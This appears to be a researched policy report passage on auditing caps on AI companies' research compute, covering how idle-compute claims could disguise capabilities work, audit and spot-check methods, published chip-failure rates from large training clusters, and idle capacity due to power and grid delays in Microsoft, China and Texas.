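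Lifland argues that any restriction on AI research can fail if a company does the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. For example, if a rule makes companies wait before using a new model internally, the auditor has to make sure that no internal chip is running the model early, even though the rule doesn't mention compute. Lifland has medium confidence in these arguments. He is most enthusiastic about a cap on compute used for AI research, and gives 10% as an example. Such a cap would cover everyday experiments as well as large training runs. If a company could keep improving its algorithms while its training runs were paused, the improvements would pile up and might all take effect at once when training resumed.

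Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, which they think is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover. Because the cap applies to small experiments too, a company could do useful forbidden work with even a few percent of its chips.

### From workload logs to published shares

The company first builds a database of every job it runs. Each entry gives the number of chip-hours, the type of chip and the time window. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, one training job takes 96,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Entries for research jobs also give the owner, the code and the data, and link to the AI agent that started the job and to any jobs that followed from it. Entries for customer requests give the account, the model, the number of tokens (the pieces of text that the model processes) and whether the exchange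 feeds into training. The company also keeps the text, unless it has promised the customer not to. Many large companies already log and label their compute use by project, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, so they would not have to start from nothing.

The company then converts all its chip-hours into H100-equivalents and publishes the ratios it used. These ratios affect the reported share of idle compute because racks not yet in use tend to hold the newest chips. Suppose a company runs 80,000 H100s and has 4,000 newer chips waiting in new racks. Its idle share is 9% if each new chip counts as two H100s and 17% if it counts as four. An outsider could redo this calculation with a different ratio only if the company also published how many chips of each type were idle.

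AI systems and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Capabilities work includes experiments on algorithms and data, the training of more capable models, and projects that advance both safety and capabilities. Dean and Larsen concede that the boundary is hard to define, but they think the exact definition matters less than making sure that work outside the capabilities category cannot do much to advance capabilities.

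Finally, the company estimates its idle compute, which Dean and Larsen define as compute that is switched off or not in use. This includes hot spares (working chips kept ready to replace failed ones), downtime, and new racks not yet in use. Their example shows one company's allocation before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
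|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer work that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer work that feeds back into training counts toward capabilities, which brings the capabilities totals to 66% and 20%. The 1% in the right-hand column is that 20% minus the 19% for research.

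Idle compute stays at 7% in both columns. This assumes that the company finds customers for much of the compute it takes from research, since customer work rises from 21% to 52%. If it couldn't find them, it really would have more idle chips, just when the cap gave it a reason to exaggerate their number. A year of disclosures from before the cap would give an auditor a baseline. AI Futures Project suggests that the government could test ways of verifying compute allocations before it enforces any limit, and such a trial would produce that baseline. A company whose idle share jumped from 7% to 15% in the month the cap took effect would then need to show what had changed.

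The normal level of idleness also depends on how fast the company is growing. If its fleet doubled every nine months, roughly the rate at which the world's stock of AI chips is growing, and each new rack took a month to start work, racks waiting to start would alone make up about 7% of its compute. If its fleet had stopped growing, a 7% idle share would have to come from spares, faults or a decision to leave chips unused.

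### How the idle line changes the research share

Suppose the company in the right-hand column is subject to a cap of 20%. It reports 20% for capabilities and 7% as idle, so according to its report it complies. If the chips reported as idle were really running capabilities experiments, the true share was 27%, and the company did over a third more capabilities work than it reported.

A regulator might try to solve this by leaving idle chips out of the total. The dishonest company would then report 20 units of capabilities work out of 93, or 21.5%, and exceed the cap. But an honest company with 20 units of capabilities work and 7 units of broken or waiting chips would report the same 21.5%, and would have to cut its capabilities work to 18.6 units because of faults it didn't choose. The dishonest company could avoid a cut by hiding slightly more of its work, recording 8.75 units as idle instead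 of 7.

Counting idle chips also lets a company lower its reported share of capabilities work without making a false statement. A company using 27 of its 100 units of compute for capabilities work could take delivery of another 35 units and leave them in racks that are not yet running. Capabilities work would then be 27 units out of 135, exactly 20%, even though the company had stopped no experiments. To prevent this, the rules could count a new rack only from the day it passes its acceptance tests, or limit how long a company may describe it as new.

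*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a hard cap on total research compute instead of a cap on research's share of compute. Under a hard cap, extra idle chips don't affect compliance. The company could still gain by recording research as idle time, so the auditor would need to check the reported idle time under either kind of cap.

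### Testing a claim of idleness

Lifland divides the audit into two checks. The first is whether the compute visible to the auditor follows the claimed allocation, and the second is whether the company is using any hidden compute. A claim that particular chips stood idle falls under the first check, provided the auditor can examine the chips as well as the workload log. The second check may find an undeclared site, but it can't show whether a declared rack was idle on a given day.

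The log alone can't prove idleness either, because it records jobs and an idle chip has none. A company might calculate idle hours by subtracting the hours in the log from the hours its chips could have run. The hours reported as idle would then include everything missing from the log, such as undeclared jobs and jobs the logging software failed to record. A careful auditor would start from an inventory of the chips, count hours as idle only if the company has evidence that they were, and list the rest as unexplained. Dean and Larsen want the disclosure to include discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, so the unexplained hours could be reported there.

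The evidence depends on why the chips were idle. For a hot spare, the scheduler (the software that assigns jobs to chips) should show when the chip last replaced a failed one, and the auditor can ask to start a test job on it. Downtime should leave fault alerts, interrupted jobs, repair tickets and parts orders with matching dates. A new rack should have a delivery note, acceptance test results and no record of earlier jobs. In each case, a power meter of the kind used in compute accounting could show that supposedly idle chips were busy.

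When a company rents its chips, its suppliers keep records too. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pays the cloud company Nscale only for capacity that has been delivered and accepted. Anthropic can also end the contract in some cases if Nscale misses its targets for delivery or availability. Both companies therefore have a reason to record delays and outages, and they have opposite interests in how long an outage is recorded as lasting. If a tenant reported weeks of downtime to its auditor but never complained to its supplier, the auditor would have good reason to doubt the claim. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon are less useful because they require minimum payments however much Anthropic uses, so the payments don't show whether the chips were working.

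The auditor can also compare the idle compute a company reports with what it tells investors. Anthropic, for example, has told investors that its customers consistently want more compute than it has. A company in that position could hardly attribute a large idle share to a lack of customers, though it could still attribute it to faults, spares and unfinished racks.

AI Futures Project mentions proof-of-work as an alternative to idleness for chips that work but have nothing permitted to do. Proof-of-work is a calculation whose only purpose is to produce an answer showing that a machine did the computation. The auditor could then check that answer instead of trying to prove that nothing had run. This would waste electricity and, like signed activity records, would not help with chips that are broken or have no power.

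An auditor could spot-check a random sample of all the idle time a company reports with little effort. Dean and Larsen want each disclosure to describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen in proportion to the compute they use. The auditor could likewise draw 30 idle chip-hours at random and compare each with the meter readings and repair records. If a tenth of the reported idle hours were false, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If the company reported 7% of its compute as idle, that tenth would be 0.7% of its compute. To recognise a false hour, the auditor needs at least one record that the company can't rewrite afterwards.

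### What an error of 6% would mean

Dean and Larsen don't consider their basic procedure robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company gains little by falsifying a disclosure that only informs the public, but it gains much more from each percentage point it hides once a cap limits research. The count can be wrong because work is missing from the records, appears under the wrong heading or takes place on compute outside the company's inventory. Dean and Larsen worry most about misclassified research and outside compute, because these can distort the figures without anyone deliberately lying. They recommend that companies state that they are doing neither. A similar statement that no job ran on the chips listed as idle would make a false entry harder to pass off as a misunderstanding.

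They argue that auditing measures beyond the basic audit could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant adversarial pressure. This figure is a forecast rather than a trial result, and a limited search up to early December 2026 found no outside test of it.

How reassuring the figure is depends on what it is a percentage of. If it means six percentage points of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities could be using 21%, which is 40% more than Dean and Larsen's cap would allow. Under Lifland's example of a 10% cap, a company that reported 10% could be using 16%, or 60% more than the limit. If it means 6% of the reported share, a company that reported 15% could be using at most 15.9%, and the error would hardly matter.

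On the first reading, an auditor could overlook almost all of a 7% idle line and stay within the margin. The regulator could lower the reported limit to 9% to be sure that true research stayed below 15%, but honest companies would lose two-fifths of their permitted research. Checking the idle line separately looks better, because idleness leaves physical evidence and the auditor doesn't have to judge what a piece of research was for. If the spot checks limited the false part of the idle line to about 1% of compute, most of the remaining uncertainty would come from classification and outside compute.

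Cankaya's doubts about relying on totals extend to the split between training and inference (running finished models), so they also apply to a disclosure of shares. But he is writing about rival states, which have more ways to deceive than a company audited in its own country. AI Futures Project also treats the two cases differently. In August, it expected auditors inside the companies, backed by government enforcement, to be sufficient for domestic rules, but wanted stronger checks built into the hardware for international agreements. It thought AI companies were unlikely to physically tamper with their own data centres.

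Those checks may take time. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, concludes that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy, and that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. He describes himself as a non-expert, but his conclusion fits the evidence that the taps and sensors researchers have tested are still at an early stage.

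### Liability and evaluators inside companies

Without reliable hardware, the accuracy of disclosures depends largely on the consequences of publishing a false figure. Dean and Larsen propose that companies disclose their compute allocation every two weeks, at first within the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of frontier developers. They want the disclosures to move as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial reports or a dedicated regulation. They expect companies would then do more internal checks, because the chief executive and the board would want to be sure of the published figures.

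That would help with mistakes and with staff who act on their own. If a research team ran experiments on hot spares without permission, the chief executive could sign a false idle figure in good faith, and the threat of liability would give the company a reason to look for such jobs before signing. It would do less to deter executives who planned the deception. They might also try to blame a false entry on the error rate stated in the disclosure. A 6% margin could hide a large false entry, which is another reason to require separate evidence for the idle line.

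Fist and colleagues, writing for the think tank IFP, point out that neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires disclosures specific to automated AI research. They urge companies to publish how they divide their compute among tasks, but they oppose requiring this by law and would reserve mandates for information about risk management. They also think the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce domestic rules today, without new technology. AI Futures Project similarly suggests that if the penalties were harsh enough, interviews with whistleblowers and legal protection for them might be enough to verify a compute allocation.

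Companies that agreed on a cap among themselves would face a different legal risk. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that American antitrust law may treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output. A company that only published its own allocation would not be making such an agreement.

Outside evaluators could check the figures from within the company. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to internal systems and training processes. With access to the scheduler, an evaluator could look for jobs on chips listed as idle, see whether researchers were waiting for chips while other chips were reported idle, and try to book a hot spare. In the weekly newsletter *AI #197*, Zvi reports that OpenAI is now allowing "at least some form of embedded evaluators".

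An evaluator with access to the scheduler sees only the chips it controls. A rack outside the scheduler would appear as neither idle nor busy, and the evaluator would need the inventory and a visit to the data centre to find it. AI Futures Project therefore lists direct auditing of compute, for example with network taps, as a separate kind of access from an employee's account. An evaluator assessing dangerous capabilities may have no reason to count racks unless the agreement with the company requires it.

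### What companies have published so far

The search found no company that had published a disclosure of this kind or announced a pilot. AI Futures Project thought it unlikely that a company would volunteer its compute allocation, because doing so isn't in its competitive interest. It noted that many companies had begun sharing information relevant to risk with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for a report on frontier risks. It gave compute allocation as an example, but that doesn't establish that every company shared its allocation or that anyone audited the figures.

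The closest published equivalent to a disclosure of idle compute is the filing Anthropic made before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Tom's Hardware calculates from the filing that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, or at most 27%, and free access to Claude cost up to an estimated $640 million. Tom's Hardware attributes the remaining $5.93 billion, about 66%, to training, research and internal use.

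That 66% matches the capabilities share in Dean and Larsen's example, but Tom's Hardware's figure is a share of spending and includes safety research and the company's everyday use of Claude. It is also the remainder after subtracting the other costs, so it may include payments for idle chips. The breakdown does not list idle compute separately or divide spending by type of chip. Anthropic describes its compute as a single resource shared by all workloads, so even a complete list of its data centres would not show which chips did research and which served customers.

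Going by the filing, if 7% of Anthropic's compute spending in those six months had gone to idle chips, the company would have paid about $630 million for them. A company that only pretends its chips are idle has no such loss to reduce, but one that really has that many idle chips will want them working. It should be able to show what it is doing about them, such as pressing suppliers, ordering parts or looking for customers.

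Outsiders can also estimate the total without the company's help. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of the compute that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI use for research and inference, as distinct from the capacity they own. Independent estimates could reveal that a disclosure omitted a large block of chips. But checking a reported idle share of 7% would require estimates of both capacity and use that are accurate to within a few percent.

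## Faults and lost time in large training clusters

The 7% idle share in Dean and Larsen's example is only an illustration. To judge a real company's figure, an auditor needs to know how much capacity honest operators lose to faults. Several AI companies have published records from large training runs. These companies were not under a compute cap, so they had no reason to invent faults, but they had an incentive to make their engineering look good, so their figures may understate ordinary losses.

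### Meta's log of the Llama 3 run

Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip Nvidia makes). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of that run, during which the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions, for example to update firmware or change the data. The other 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributes about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the unexpected interruptions, the GPUs' memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35.

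Meta still spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training. Software handled most of the failures, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. MFU ranged from 38% to 43%, depending on the stage of training.

The log contains an arithmetic mistake. Meta gives the 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the total, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The counts add up to 419, while the percentages add up to only about 95, so the counts are probably right. If so, GPU problems of all kinds caused 64% of the unexpected interruptions, not 58.7% as Meta states. Honest records contain errors like this, so an error alone does not show concealment.

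### Four losses behind one utilization figure

A single figure for utilization can combine interrupted jobs, chips out of service, spares and slow software, which leave different evidence.

Interruptions waste a lot of time because training usually keeps all the chips in step, so one failure stops the whole job until the operator has replaced the faulty machine and reloaded the last checkpoint. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an effective training time of up to 97% on 9,600 chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta, 2026) reports 95–97% for a recurring job on about 32,000 chips. On 100,000 chips, however, the Meta researchers expect a failure every 18 minutes, with a stoppage of up to 10 minutes. A 10-minute stoppage leaves 8 minutes in every 18 for training, or 44%. Their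 new method restarts only the affected part of the job, which raises the figure to 80%.

An honest operator of a very large job could therefore lose more than half its chip-hours even though almost all its chips worked. If the job failed every 18 minutes, the operator should be able to show dated records of about 560 restarts a week.

When hardware fails, Google can usually keep the training job running on fewer chips instead of stopping it. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that hardware interruptions occurred several times an hour, but the chips still spent 93.4% of the time computing. About 4.5% of the training steps they computed were repeats or returns to an earlier checkpoint while engineers looked for problems in the model. An auditor who counted only the steps that led to the finished model would be unable to account for that computation, even though the chips had done it for the declared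 job.

The number of chips out of service is not in Meta's log, but it can be estimated. If hardware caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions, it caused about six a day. If each took an eight-chip server out of service for five days, about 240 chips, or 1.5% of the total, would have been awaiting repair at any time. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) uses recovery times of three to five days in a simulation and suggests that these may be too short for hardware in high demand.

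A failed chip can also idle the healthy chips grouped with it. In the same simulation, the share of chips out of action was above 0.1% for 81% of the time. When the job tied chips together in groups of 64, losing 0.1% of them was enough to reduce the available share of the cluster to 94%. Most of the idle chips in such a group would pass a test.

Operators also keep spare machines in reserve. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) describes a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 chips that kept three of its 63 servers, or 4.8%, in reserve. Microsoft held back 3.4% of a cluster of newly introduced accelerators, according to *SIGMA* (2025). In ByteDance's tests, a job on 1,024 machines needed four on standby, or about 0.4%. The share an operator needs depends on how often machines fail and how quickly it can repair them, so an auditor can ask how the operator calculated its reserve.

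Slow software keeps chips busy but reduces how much they get done. ByteDance raised MFU by factors of 1.25 and 1.58 during two training runs by improving the code. Microsoft reached an MFU of only 21% on its new accelerators. A few slow machines can also hold up the rest. Lablup cites research in which such delays wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours, mostly because work was divided unevenly rather than because parts were broken. Operators may also slow chips deliberately. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes about 83,000 GB200 chips limited to 80% of their rated power because running more chips at lower power gave about 11% more total output. The reason those chips ran below their rated speed would not appear in a fault log.

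The four losses multiply:

*share of theoretical peak = (1 − share out of service − share held as spares) × effective training time × MFU*

A cluster delivers 36% of its theoretical peak if 1.5% of its chips are out of service, 4% are held as spares, its effective training time is 95% and its MFU is 40%. A cluster with 20% of its chips out of service and an MFU of 50% also delivers 36%, if the other values are the same. The first cluster loses about 10% of its chip-hours to faults and spares, and the second about 27%. An auditor who sees only the 36% can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from broken chips.

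### From interruptions to a base rate

Running 16,384 chips for 54 days gives about 21.2 million chip-hours, so Meta had one unexpected interruption per 51,000 chip-hours. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have one every 30 minutes. Meta says it used "up to" 16,384 chips, so the true total may be lower and the rate somewhat higher.

The table compares this with rates calculated from other clusters. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) covers a year with 128 second-hand chips, and *TrainMover* (2024) quotes a Meta figure for jobs on 1,024 chips. The figure for Salpekar and colleagues assumes eight chips per server.

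| Source | Chips | Event counted | Chip-hours per event | Interval on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues | About 32,000 | Interruption | 83,000 | 50 minutes |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 | Unexpected interruption | 51,000 | 30 minutes |
| Lablup | 504 | Failure event | 39,000 | 23 minutes |
| *DumpsterCluster* | 128 | Incident | 19,000 | 12 minutes |
| *TrainMover* | 1,024 | Job failure | 8,100 | 5 minutes |
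| *SIGMA* | Over 1,600 | Disruption | 7,000 | 4 minutes |

These rates differ by a factor of twelve, partly because the operators counted different events. Extrapolating to larger clusters is uncertain even within one company. Meta's experience with 32,000 chips implies an interruption every 50 minutes on 100,000 chips, but Salpekar and colleagues expect one every 18 minutes. Failure rates also change over time, and *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* cites a sevenfold variation within one cluster of 16,000 chips. Comparing a claim with a base rate can therefore reveal an error of a factor of fifty, but not one of a factor of two.

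None of these figures measures how often chips fail permanently. A job that depends on very many parts will stop often even if each part is reliable. *MCCL* (2026) gives the example of network links that last five years on average. With 100,000 of them, the first failure would probably come within half an hour.

Most faults also don't destroy hardware. In Lablup's classification of Nvidia's error codes, some errors require only restarting the program, while others require resetting the chip or rebooting the server. Of the 58 incidents in *DumpsterCluster*, eight required a replacement part, and only one of those parts was a GPU. A count of interruptions can include the same fault several times. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers.

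Meta's log still gives a rough ceiling on permanent chip losses. If each of the 268 GPU-related interruptions had destroyed a different chip, Meta would have lost 1.6% of its chips in 54 days, or about 11% in a year. This isn't a strict maximum, because the count leaves out any chips that failed before they joined the job. But a developer that reported 20% of its H100s dead after two months would be claiming about twelve times the ceiling, and would need strong evidence.

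### Evidence that chips are broken

The developer's error logs are the easiest evidence to obtain and the easiest to falsify, but their details can still be revealing. A log full of errors that a program restart would fix doesn't support a claim that chips are dead. The same error can also have different causes. In one month of large jobs at ByteDance, engineers traced 41 of 62 illegal memory accesses to their own code and the other 21 to the infrastructure. Google repeated about 0.25% of its training steps because it suspected that a chip had silently returned a wrong result, and only 6% of those repeats confirmed a hardware fault.

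Logs become more credible when outsiders hold copies. Lablup's cluster sent its monitoring data to a system shared by five organisations, including Nvidia's Korean branch and the storage supplier. A developer under a cap could set up a similar system before any dispute arose, which would make it hard to add a fault to the records later without the others noticing.

Evidence from replacement orders and returned parts depends less on the developer, because the vendor keeps its own records. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. The verifier can compare serial numbers and dates in the developer's log with those in the vendor's, and ask to inspect the returned parts. Microsoft's training platform automatically sends a repair ticket with diagnostic data to a separate team, which takes over the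 faulty machine, but that team's records still belong to Microsoft. A vendor in the same country as the developer may also be under pressure from the government bound by the cap.

If many chips are broken, somebody should be repairing them. In a steady state, the number of chips in repair equals the number that fail each day multiplied by the average number of days a repair takes. A developer that reports 5,000 chips in repair and 50 failures a day is therefore claiming an average repair time of 100 days. Microsoft at first took about 116 hours to return a server to use, and later about 12. A shortage of parts or technicians could explain 100 days, but the developer should then have unfilled parts orders or job vacancies.

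Tickets and staff rosters are the developer's own records, but the verifier can also interview technicians and outside contractors. The verifier should allow for difficult repairs too, because poor diagnosis can leave more chips out of service even when the failure rate stays the same. *HardwareDx* (2026) describes a diagnostic system that cut the average repair time for H100 machines by 18.3% in a live trial. The earlier system had trouble with machines that had several faults at once.

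Testing randomly chosen chips relies least on the developer's records. Suppose a developer lists 15,000 dead chips, but only 5,000 have failed. The verifier picks serial numbers at random from the list, finds those chips in their racks and tests them in working servers, so that a bad cable or power supply can't make a healthy chip look dead. Two-thirds of the listed chips would run, so the chance of picking five and finding them all dead is 0.4%. If the verifier tests 60 chips and none works, it can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the listed chips are usable.

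A chip that passes the test doesn't prove that the developer lied. When ByteDance can't locate a fault quickly, it may remove a whole group of eight machines, even though usually only one or two are faulty. An honest developer's list of out-of-service machines could therefore include healthy ones for a while. Some faults are also hard to reproduce. Wan and colleagues found that Nvidia's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of the chips that silently corrupt data, and in one case they needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the faulty machines. Meta looks for such chips by running identical training steps on many servers and comparing the results, and a verifier could do the same. The developer should also list failed chips separately from chips removed only as a precaution, because the test should give different results for the two groups.

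### When an unusual failure rate is honest

Hardware tends to fail more often at the beginning and end of its life. *AIReSim* (2026) describes this as a bathtub-shaped curve, with mostly random failures in the middle and more systematic ones at both ends. According to *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), the model's developers cut the daily hardware failure rate in their new cluster from 2% to 0.1%, partly by dealing with recurring faults. They also found that machines that had failed once were more likely to fail again, even after repair. A developer may therefore have a good reason to keep a repaired machine out of a large job even if it passes every test.

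A bad batch of parts can raise the fault rate in a mature cluster. Storage drives and other devices attached to Meta's servers at first caused few interruptions but later became a major cause, partly because a firmware bug made drives stop accepting data. Faults of this kind should be concentrated in one product, production batch or firmware version, and other customers should report them too. If dead chips are spread evenly across every batch, a bad batch would not explain them.

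Microsoft's cluster is the best documented case of immature chips. Its first installation of more than 1,600 accelerators averaged 5.5 disruptions a day, many with symptoms that had no error code. Between March and July 2025, the share of chip-hours available rose from about 86% to about 98%, while effective use rose from 12% to 94%. Faults therefore explain only part of the low use in March, because most of the available chip-hours also went unused.

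There is less evidence about the newest and most disputed hardware. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports that Nvidia's GB200 systems are unreliable and that the backplane, which connects the chips in a rack, causes downtime. A limited search found no public failure log for a large GB200 cluster or for a cluster of Chinese-made chips. A verifier would therefore have no good base rate for checking a developer's claim that such chips fail unusually often. It would have to rely mainly on random tests and on whether the developer's failure rate fell as its engineers learned to use the hardware.

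## Chips that lack power, buildings or customers

A working chip sits idle if its owner lacks a building, electricity, cooling or work for it to do. In these cases, error logs and random hardware tests will not explain the shortfall. Utilities, customers and regulators hold most of the relevant evidence, and some of it is visible from the air.

A developer that is short of customers can start another large job at once, including a forbidden one, but a developer that is short of electricity can't. The verifier therefore has to find out whether the developer lacks customers or power.

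### Microsoft's chips in storage

In November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that he might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", and that this was his problem at the time. He said he had enough chips but too few "warm shells", according to Redmondmag's *Generation AI* (2025). A warm shell is an empty data centre that already has power and the other infrastructure servers need.

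His remarks, as reported, give no number of chips, location or length of time, so nobody can convert them into chip-hours. Techzine's *Satya Nadella* explains that he was answering a question about the chance of a compute surplus in the next two to three years. The head of a company that is spending heavily on data centres would rather tell investors that it lacks power than that it lacks customers. Even so, admitting that expensive chips are in storage is awkward for him, so his remarks are good evidence that the problem existed, though not of its size.

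Chips in storage would be among the easier cases to check under a compute cap. An inspector could match serial numbers to delivery notes, count the crates and seal them until a building is ready. Chips already installed in a data hall without power are harder to check, because somebody could connect the power after the inspector leaves.

### China's unused data centres

The highest reported share of idle capacity is in China. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) summarises an MIT Technology Review investigation, which cites Chinese news outlets for the claim that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was unused. Reuters (2025) reported in July that four unnamed sources estimated utilisation at 20–30%. The figures are compatible, but they may share an origin, and neither report explains how its figure was measured.

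Reuters also searched government procurement documents, which are firmer evidence, and found more than 100 cancelled data-centre projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023. That supports the claim of weak demand, but cancellations don't show how many chips sat idle in finished data centres.

Most of the new centres had planned to rent out chips for training models. According to AIwire, more than 140 companies registered to build large models in 2024, but only about 10% were still active at the end of the year. Demand shifted toward running finished models, which works best close to users, and many of the new sites were in remote western provinces. Some also mixed Nvidia chips with Chinese ones, which made the chips hard to combine into one service.

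The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* attributes the idleness in the west to weak demand, slow network connections and a shortage of skilled staff. It reports that some data centres ran at 20–30% of capacity even though the region had cheap renewable power and at times cut its output by more than 30%, so a lack of electricity doesn't explain the low use.

A slow connection to the coast makes a data centre unattractive to a company that has to answer customers immediately. It matters much less for training, which generally doesn't happen in real time. So even if a developer proved that a western site was useless for its commercial service, the site might still have been able to train a model.

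By April 2026, a computing shortage had led to overloaded or suspended services at the developers MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI, according to Caixin Global's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026). But The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026) cites a Communist Party journal's complaint that some local centres had bought chips too weak for current models, and gives a national rack occupancy of 71.4% at the end of June.

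Global Times' *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* attributes the same 71.4% to the industry ministry but calls it the utilisation rate of computing facilities. The two descriptions aren't equivalent, because an occupied rack can hold idle servers and an empty rack may hold no chips at all. The Korea Times also reports the research firm SemiAnalysis's view that many older buildings are physically unsuitable for AI servers and expensive to convert, which is how vacancies and shortages can exist together.

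The 2025 and 2026 figures do not necessarily show a recovery either. Global Times reports that China's AI computing capacity grew by 177% in the year to June 2026. Unless operators retired a lot of older hardware, nearly two-thirds of the June 2026 capacity was less than a year old, so the reports from 2025 describe a much smaller stock.

Operators have had reasons to overstate how heavily their data centres are used. The Strategist says that Beijing wants every data centre to reach at least 60% utilisation and opposes new large ones in cities where existing sites run below 50%. A usage cap would instead give operators a reason to understate use, so the verifier should compare their reports to planners with their declarations under the cap.

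Lack of demand also shows up as price cuts, expired contracts and unsold capacity on cloud marketplaces. The verifier could test a claim of low demand by having a third party place an unannounced order for a large block of chips at the advertised price. If the operator can't deliver, the chips are probably busy or unable to run.

### The wait for a grid connection in Texas

Delays in connecting data centres to the grid are easier to date, because governments and grid operators announce them. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* distinguishes two pauses that Texas imposed in 2026. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking a connection. ERCOT, which operates the main Texas grid, responded by pausing approvals to switch on data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. On 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to halt permits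 for data centres.

The regulator was issuing permits again by 16 November, but National Law Review found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted its own pause, although many reports treated the freeze as over. The publication expected two ERCOT reports by 10 December and a discussion among the state's utility commissioners a week later. The outlook after that is also uncertain because the incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

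None of these accounts gives the number of chips waiting at finished sites, so they show that the pause could leave chips idle but not that it has. A verifier could still check an operator's claim that the pause was the cause. The site would have to be at least 75 MW, ready to operate and without approval when the pause began. The pause would not explain idle chips at a site that was already running.

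A place in the queue for a grid connection is weak evidence of anything. In August, ERCOT's queue held more than 1,800 projects totalling over 474 GW, while the Texas grid's record demand is a little over 90 GW. Thomas Gleeson, the chair of the utility commission, said that much of this load would never arrive. ERCOT has since provisionally put 204 projects, totalling 66.4 GW, in its top tier and excluded 373 projects, totalling 302.2 GW, from its first group study.

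Applicants sometimes ask for the same power in several places. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, explains that a 2025 Texas law makes them disclose duplicate requests in the state, prove that they control the site and pay for most of the grid upgrades. The commission's staff have also proposed a standard contract with a minimum bill based on the peak demand a customer reserves. A developer that has paid for upgrades and accepted a minimum bill has given much stronger evidence that it wants the power than one that has only joined the queue.

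Grid delays don't necessarily leave chips without power. Kern observes that the projects actually under construction in Texas tend to supply their own power, and mentions a plant that Chevron is building for Microsoft with no grid connection.

### How many chips a power supply can run

A power shortage limits how much a developer can compute, and the verifier can estimate the limit:

*chips at full power = power supply ÷ power needed per chip, including overhead*

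Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and each needs 1.4 kW, including its share of cooling, networking and ordinary processors, so the site needs 140 MW. If the supply is only 84 MW, about 60,000 chips can run at full power. Over 30 days, the shortage explains why the other 40,000 chips left 28.8 million of the site's 72 million chip-hours unused. If the verifier can account for the work of only 50,000 chips, the other 10,000 that had power need a different explanation.

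The verifier should check the assumed power per chip by metering some racks. If better cooling meant the real figure was 1.2 kW, the same 84 MW would run 70,000 chips. A developer that wanted to excuse more idle chips would quote a higher figure. A site just below the Texas threshold of 75 MW, which the pause didn't cover, could run more than 50,000 such chips.

Even if the figures are accurate, 84 MW could run more than 60,000 chips if each chip drew less power. Chips become less efficient as they approach their highest speed, so reducing their power by a fifth reduces their speed by less than a fifth. The GB200 cluster mentioned earlier gained about 11% in total output by running more chips at 80% power. If the chips in the example behaved the same way, and the overhead fell in proportion, 84 MW would run 75,000 of them, which would do as much work as about 67,000 at full power.

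If each chip ran at 60% power, all 100,000 could run at once. The 11% gain may not continue that far, but if each chip kept three-quarters of its speed, the site would do the work of 75,000 chips at full power. The power shortage would then explain losing only a quarter of the site's capacity, rather than two-fifths.

An honest developer that is short of power has a good reason to run its chips this way. If it leaves 40,000 chips switched off and runs the rest at full power, the verifier should ask why. The reason may be simple, such as a hall that has no connection yet.

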